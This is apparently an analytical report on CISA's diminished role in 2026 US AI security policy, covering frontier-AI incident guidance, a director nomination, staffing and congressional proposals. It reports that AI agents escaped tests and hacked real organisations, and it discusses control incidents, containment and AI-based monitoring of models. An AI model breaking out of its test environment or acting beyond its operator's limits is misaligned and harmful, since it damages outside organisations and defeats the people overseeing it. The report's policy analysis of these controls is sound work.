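In October 2026 CISA and two other agencies issued guidance for the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Johnson (2026) reported on the guidance on October 16, in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Johnson added that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes were possible, though this is a guess about cases nobody has found.

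The link in Johnson's article leads to a CISA file on handling election mail, so readers can't use it to check his account. The actual document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), mostly supports his account. Its three authors are the NSA, CISA and, listed first, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Johnson notes that "super intelligence" is now the government's preferred term for AI. The document's definition of an agent covers AI systems that can use tools and act on their own towards a goal, whether or not they are cleverer than people.

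The agencies organised their advice around what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An AI system that follows an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because somebody did instruct it. The agencies say an ordinary cybersecurity incident has a computer system or information as its target, while a control incident has an AI system as its source.

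This is a real change from CISA's 2023 advice, which treated AI mainly as software that developers had to protect from attackers, both in the secure-by-design argument and in the guidelines with the UK. The October guidance still builds on standard security practice, but developers now also have to keep the software from harming other people.

Johnson writes that the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies use that word for all ten of their practices. In his judgement, it is the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models. To contain an agent, the agencies advise companies to limit what it can reach, watch what it does and be able to stop it quickly.

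According to Johnson, the guidance also calls on executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This seems wise, because pausing can set a company back against its rivals and a junior tester may hesitate to order it. An executive who was told about the risks and restarted the work anyway will also find it hard to claim not to have known about them if something goes wrong.

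In the document, the agencies tell companies to "partner with independent external auditors and evaluators", which is firmer than Johnson's wording that companies should be "more open" to working with independent auditors.

Johnson connected this advice to critics' complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies don't work with more established cybersecurity or incident response firms.

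Johnson doesn't name these critics. One of his links leads to his story from two days earlier, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). It covers a letter in which Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing. The October guidance recommends independent testing but doesn't require it.

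The critics are right that a handful of small organisations can check only a limited amount. It's less clear that established security firms would do better, because they know how to investigate a break-in, but predicting what a new model will do takes a different skill. The guidance doesn't settle the question, because its phrase "auditors and evaluators" seems broad enough to include METR.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests, because the tests produce so much data. Experts told CyberScoop that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best.

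Johnson wrote that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI to watch the models, but in the sentence he quoted in support, the agencies tell companies to have both people and AI systems test their safeguards before putting them to use. That sentence doesn't address who should watch the models afterwards.

He also left out the reporting practices. After an incident, the agencies want companies to coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information publicly. These practices may matter more to outsiders than anything else in the document, because an organisation that a test agent has broken into may have no other way of learning what happened. But the guidance doesn't require companies to follow them, and neither did CISA's playbook of January 2025.

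In a press release on October 20, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance's definition also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A company that relied on the press release might therefore ignore harmless incidents that could have warned it of a serious one.

### What the publications show about capacity

CISA did well in this period on two measures from its AI roadmap, the number of publications and the share of AI documents produced with partners, but these are weak evidence of how well the agency was doing overall.

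Joint guidance lets an agency keep publishing with fewer people, because others share the drafting. Each document had three to nine signatories, always including the NSA. A signature doesn't show how much of the work CISA did. The best evidence is the December 2025 document, which names CISA and its Australian counterpart as co-authors and the other seven agencies as collaborators. So CISA probably still had people who could lead this kind of work several months after its chief AI officer and the main architects of secure by design had left.

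Its role in the October 2026 guidance is less certain. CyberScoop's search-engine summary of Johnson's article describes the agencies as "led by CISA and the NSA", but the document lists the NIST centre first and CISA last, and the NSA said it was joining the NIST centre. The order of names doesn't prove who did the work, but NIST is also leading related work on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The future work it describes includes updating NIST's guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

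CISA was also late to get full use of at least one new model. In *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 17 that the agency had received full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview about a week earlier and still had no clear guidance from the White House. CISA had already published its guide on agents by then. The delay doesn't discredit the guide, since advice on limiting an agent's access doesn't depend on any one model. But it suggests that CISA had less chance than it should have had to learn for itself what new models could do.

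Helping people use guidance takes far more staff than writing it. A few experts can draft principles for every waterworks in the country, but someone has to visit the waterworks that can't apply them alone. CISA was cutting back on this kind of help. Alger (2026) reported in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency planned to roll back services that support critical infrastructure. In late October, Geller (2026) wrote in *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* that the agency was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" as it promised to deepen its partnerships.

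The four documents therefore show that CISA could still contribute expert advice on AI. They are poor evidence that it could help anyone follow that advice. Because compliance is voluntary, the number of documents also does not indicate how many organisations changed what they do.

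## CISA's leadership and its part in federal AI policy in 2026

On November 19, 2026, the Senate homeland security committee questioned Michael LoSapio, Trump's choice to direct CISA. LoSapio was chief information security officer of Palantir, a data and AI company that works extensively with the US military. When Trump nominated him ten days earlier, the agency had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026).

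### LoSapio's hearing

LoSapio's nomination hearing lasted less than an hour, far less time than Congress had spent on earlier nominees for the job, according to Johnson's (2026) *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. LoSapio shared the hearing with other Trump nominees, whom Republicans were hurrying to confirm before Democrats took over Congress in January. Johnson wrote that LoSapio and the senators spent little of the time on his plans for the agency.

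Widespread technology outages had hit the country the week before. When they came up, LoSapio said organisations should know which systems they run, look for weaknesses and check that they have installed patches. This is sound advice, but CISA has given it for years, and it doesn't explain what he would do as director.

The exchanges about funding were more partisan. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, asked what would happen to CISA if Democrats didn't fund it. LoSapio said the effect would be "catastrophic", like calling 911 and having nobody pick up. Johnson corrected this in his article, writing that past shutdowns had hampered the agency but that it would keep operating under emergency appropriations.

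Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, then asked about the cuts of the past two years and the White House's proposal to cut hundreds of millions of dollars more. LoSapio replied that he couldn't assess them as an outsider. Johnson's paraphrase of her question mentions "thousands of firings", which is too high, since roughly 1,000 people left in early 2025 and most of them took buyouts. But the cuts were large and public, so LoSapio could have given a rough opinion.

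*CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports other answers in which LoSapio went a little further. He promised to study where the agency had gaps and bring the committee a "gap analysis". He said he would ask for more money if the analysis showed a need for it, but he didn't "necessarily believe more money means more security". He made no commitment to hire more staff.

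AI barely came up. LoSapio told the committee that he would work with the government's national laboratories to give defenders tools, including AI. He didn't say which tools, or who would help small utilities use them.

LoSapio's answers about January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol, caused the most trouble. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked whether the Capitol was attacked that day. LoSapio said he didn't believe it was, and stood by that when Blumenthal pressed him. Blumenthal told him he had "disqualified" himself. Johnson reported that the committee's Democrats posted the exchange online and urged the Senate to reject LoSapio.

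Johnson mentions the 2020 election only in the line below his headline. ABC News' *Trump’s CISA pick rejects Jan. 6 as an 'attack'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Blumenthal asked who had won the popular vote and that LoSapio refused to answer a question about "an election six years ago".

Blumenthal puts such questions to many of Trump's nominees, and several others have also avoided calling January 6 an attack, so LoSapio's answers are less unusual than the headlines make them seem. But they matter more at CISA than at most agencies because CISA helps protect voting systems. A future director may have to tell the public that an election was secure while the president says it was rigged, as Chris Krebs did in 2020.

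### The holds, and Plankey's failed nomination

Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, responded by planning to place holds on the nomination, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A hold is a senator's notice that they will object to moving a nomination forward quickly. The Senate can still confirm the nominee, but its leaders have to spend more time on the vote.

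There was little time left to confirm LoSapio. Matishak expected the committee to vote only after the Thanksgiving recess, and Johnson noted that LoSapio was competing with dozens of other nominees for floor time. If the nomination is still pending when this Congress ends, Trump will have to resubmit it, according to The Dispute Index's *CISA nominee LoSapio says Jan. 6 was not an attack; senators react* (2026). It would then go to a committee led by Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who had asked LoSapio about restoring the agency. LoSapio gave her only "high-level answers", according to Geller's *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026).

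Five days after the hearing, a CISA spokesperson backed LoSapio, praising his "technical expertise, leadership, and real-world experience" in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026).

Trump's previous nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after his nomination stalled in the Senate. Wyden had blocked Plankey too, but the administration could have met Wyden's demand by publishing a telecommunications document. Wyden's objection to LoSapio concerns the nominee's own views, so the administration can't do much about it.

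Nick Andersen has run the agency as acting director since February 2026. He replaced Madhu Gottumukkala, who lost the post after a series of scandals.

### A back seat on AI

While CISA waited for a director, other parts of the government led the response to AI models that can hack. In the spring, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* quoted an industry source who described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Andersen joined early White House calls with technology and security leaders about the new models, but another source said he had little influence.

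For example, other agencies got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview before CISA did. Officials feared the model would make cyberattacks much more powerful. By DiMolfetta's account, CISA got full access only around June 10. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version built on the same base model, on June 9, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. So CISA, which is supposed to warn the country about such tools, seems to have received the full version at about the time the public got a modified one.

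It also had no chief AI officer to lead the work. Axios reported that CISA had never replaced Lisa Einstein.

A draft of Trump's executive order on AI security gave CISA a modest part. It would join the White House and the NSA in helping the Treasury Department set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and their fixes. Axios called this a shift from the agency's central role in finding and warning about flaws that attackers can exploit. The Stimson Center describes the clearinghouse in the final order of June 2 as a way to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. The two descriptions differ so much that the draft is a poor guide to CISA's role under the final order.

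#### The White House task force

Geller (2026) reported in early October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA was also "nowhere to be seen" in the White House's new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported that the agency was still missing on November 2. The task force appears to be the body that Axios calls the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, Trump's AI czar and director of national intelligence.

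Geller's evidence is that officials left CISA out of public discussions about the task force, but CISA staff may still have advised the task force privately. The agency also still had some role in the government's AI work, since it signed the October guidance for frontier AI companies.

Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. Former officials had given Axios more detailed reasons months earlier, while discussing the agency's reduced role in general. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing and how industry was responding, but now lacked the "bench strength". Suzanne Spaulding, who led the DHS office that became CISA, said the agency should help write the plan instead of waiting for orders. An industry source said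 the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

The last of these complaints is the most practical. Suppose staff at the town waterworks discover that someone has used an AI tool to break into the computers that control the chlorine pumps. They need to know whom to call, and that person needs to warn other waterworks with the same equipment, preferably the same day. CISA has regional staff and contacts with operators for this purpose. A task force can set policy from Washington, but to warn the other waterworks it would have to use CISA's contacts or spend months making its own.

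At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA had worked on much the same problem in its January 2025 playbook.

A seat on the task force wouldn't by itself protect the waterworks. Axios noted that some experts had doubted how well CISA secured infrastructure even before the cuts. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, thought a secondary role focused on cybersecurity was probably the best the agency could now expect.

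Officials have avoided the question. CISA didn't answer Axios in the spring. In November, White House spokesperson Liz Huston told Sabin that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach" and cited the creation of the Super Intelligence Force as evidence that Trump took cybersecurity seriously. Her reply doesn't explain why CISA, the government's main civilian cyber agency, had no visible part in it.

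Clayton gained more power over cybersecurity that month when he replaced Sean Cairncross as acting national cyber director, the White House official who coordinates cyber policy. A senior administration official told Sabin that Clayton would stay only until the Senate confirmed a successor. Trump had chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. A former CISA official thought the change could concentrate more authority in the White House. Another official feared that the administration would leave companies to explain cyber crises to the public.

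### Hiring, automation and a request for a review

Andersen has been trying to rebuild the workforce. Early in 2026 he planned to hire about 300 people. By September roughly 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance, and he was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). In November, Sabin reported that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance and that Andersen planned at least 600 more hires.

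Those two groups total about 1,000 people, close to the number who left in early 2025. But the figures count candidates and plans, and don't show how many people have started work. The September and November figures also differ slightly in what they count, because November's includes people who hadn't yet reached the clearance stage.

The choice of regional staff makes sense, because they work directly with infrastructure operators, who have been getting less help from the agency, as McKay (2026) wrote in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*

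The administration has also been inconsistent about whether it wants a bigger agency. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said his department had a plan to rebuild CISA over the next year. Yet the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut more than $700 million and nearly 900 positions, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. Axios put the proposed loss at up to 766 full-time employees. Either cut would be larger than the 600 extra hires Andersen planned. Congress decides the budget, but LoSapio has refused to commit to more staff, so Andersen's plan might not survive a change of director.

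CISA hopes automation will let its remaining analysts do more. In May, two of its technology officials described the gains (CyberScoop, *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support*, 2026). Tammy Barbour, acting chief of application management, said the biggest gains by far were in security operations, where AI helps analysts sort serious threats from noise. AI also helped staff answer questions from the agency's customers and move data between systems. Lauren Wind, acting deputy chief technology officer, was looking for similar gains in human resources, contracting and finance, partly so analysts could focus on problems such as malware.

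Neither Barbour nor Wind gave figures, and they were speaking at an event named after UiPath, which sells automation software. But they were frank about the difficulties. Barbour said the work was "still kind of in our infancy", because the agency had old systems to modernise and employees who wouldn't give up their spreadsheets. Wind said automation was much harder for an organisation that hadn't decided how to structure its data. She thought people were "pretty good" with generative AI but still catching up with industry on agents. CISA had published its advice on agents four days earlier.

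The use that Barbour praised most also resembles one already in CISA's 2024 inventory, sorting threat intelligence with AI. This suggests that the agency has improved at an existing task, but it isn't evidence that software has replaced the people who left. AI that sorts alerts can't visit a waterworks or rebuild trust with a company whose contact at CISA has left.

In August, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, and several Democratic colleagues asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the cuts had affected CISA's work. They complained in their letter that little was known about how the agency had replaced lost knowledge, and cited industry leaders and local officials who had told a senator about "reduced responsiveness and support". GAO confirmed that it had the request but hadn't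 yet decided whether to accept it. Only Democrats made the request, but an independent review could reveal more about what CISA has lost, because GAO's staff could check internal records that reporters have mostly had to learn about from anonymous sources.

### What Congress may do next

Weakness at CISA would matter less if another agency were closely supervising AI companies. However, security professionals raised questions about the "glaring absence of federal oversight" and of truly independent review at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the photo caption for Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) in his CyberScoop author archive. That phrase is slightly too strong, given the screening the Stimson Center described in June. But AI agents broke out and hacked other organisations during tests, so screening shortly before release may come too late.

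In August, Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, covered a proposal that would give CISA a much larger part in AI policy. The report he covered called for the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. AI companies would gain access to federal services and tools, but CISA would have to support another demanding industry while it was still short of people to help the existing ones.

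House Democrats are more interested in making AI companies follow rules. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that at a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, they promised investigations and new constraints in response to the hacks by AI agents. Two Democrats and a Republican had already outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously, and set up ways to work with the government and outside researchers. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, whereas the October guidance that CISA signed is voluntary.

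Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, also wanted Congress to require tests for dangerous cyber capabilities before release. Companies would have to report serious incidents to "any relevant federal regulators". That wording does not specify whether CISA would receive the reports.

Republicans and industry groups at the hearing preferred to use existing laws. Representative Eric Burlison pointed to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and warned that a rule written over two or three years could be out of date by the time it took effect. His concern about speed is reasonable, but Johnson noted a serious problem with relying on that law. It makes people criminally liable only if they intended to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to break in.

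Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another nonprofit, argued that people were still responsible, because they designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He said the law could require them to take reasonable care. That duty suits accidental hacks better than criminal law does, since a careless company can be at fault without intending a break-in. Rules on what counts as reasonable care in an AI test, and on who checks, would still help.

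Investigations are more likely than a new law in the short term. Democrats can open them once they control the committees in January, while a law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Johnson's archive includes a story on the president doubling down on a "hands-off approach to AI regulation".
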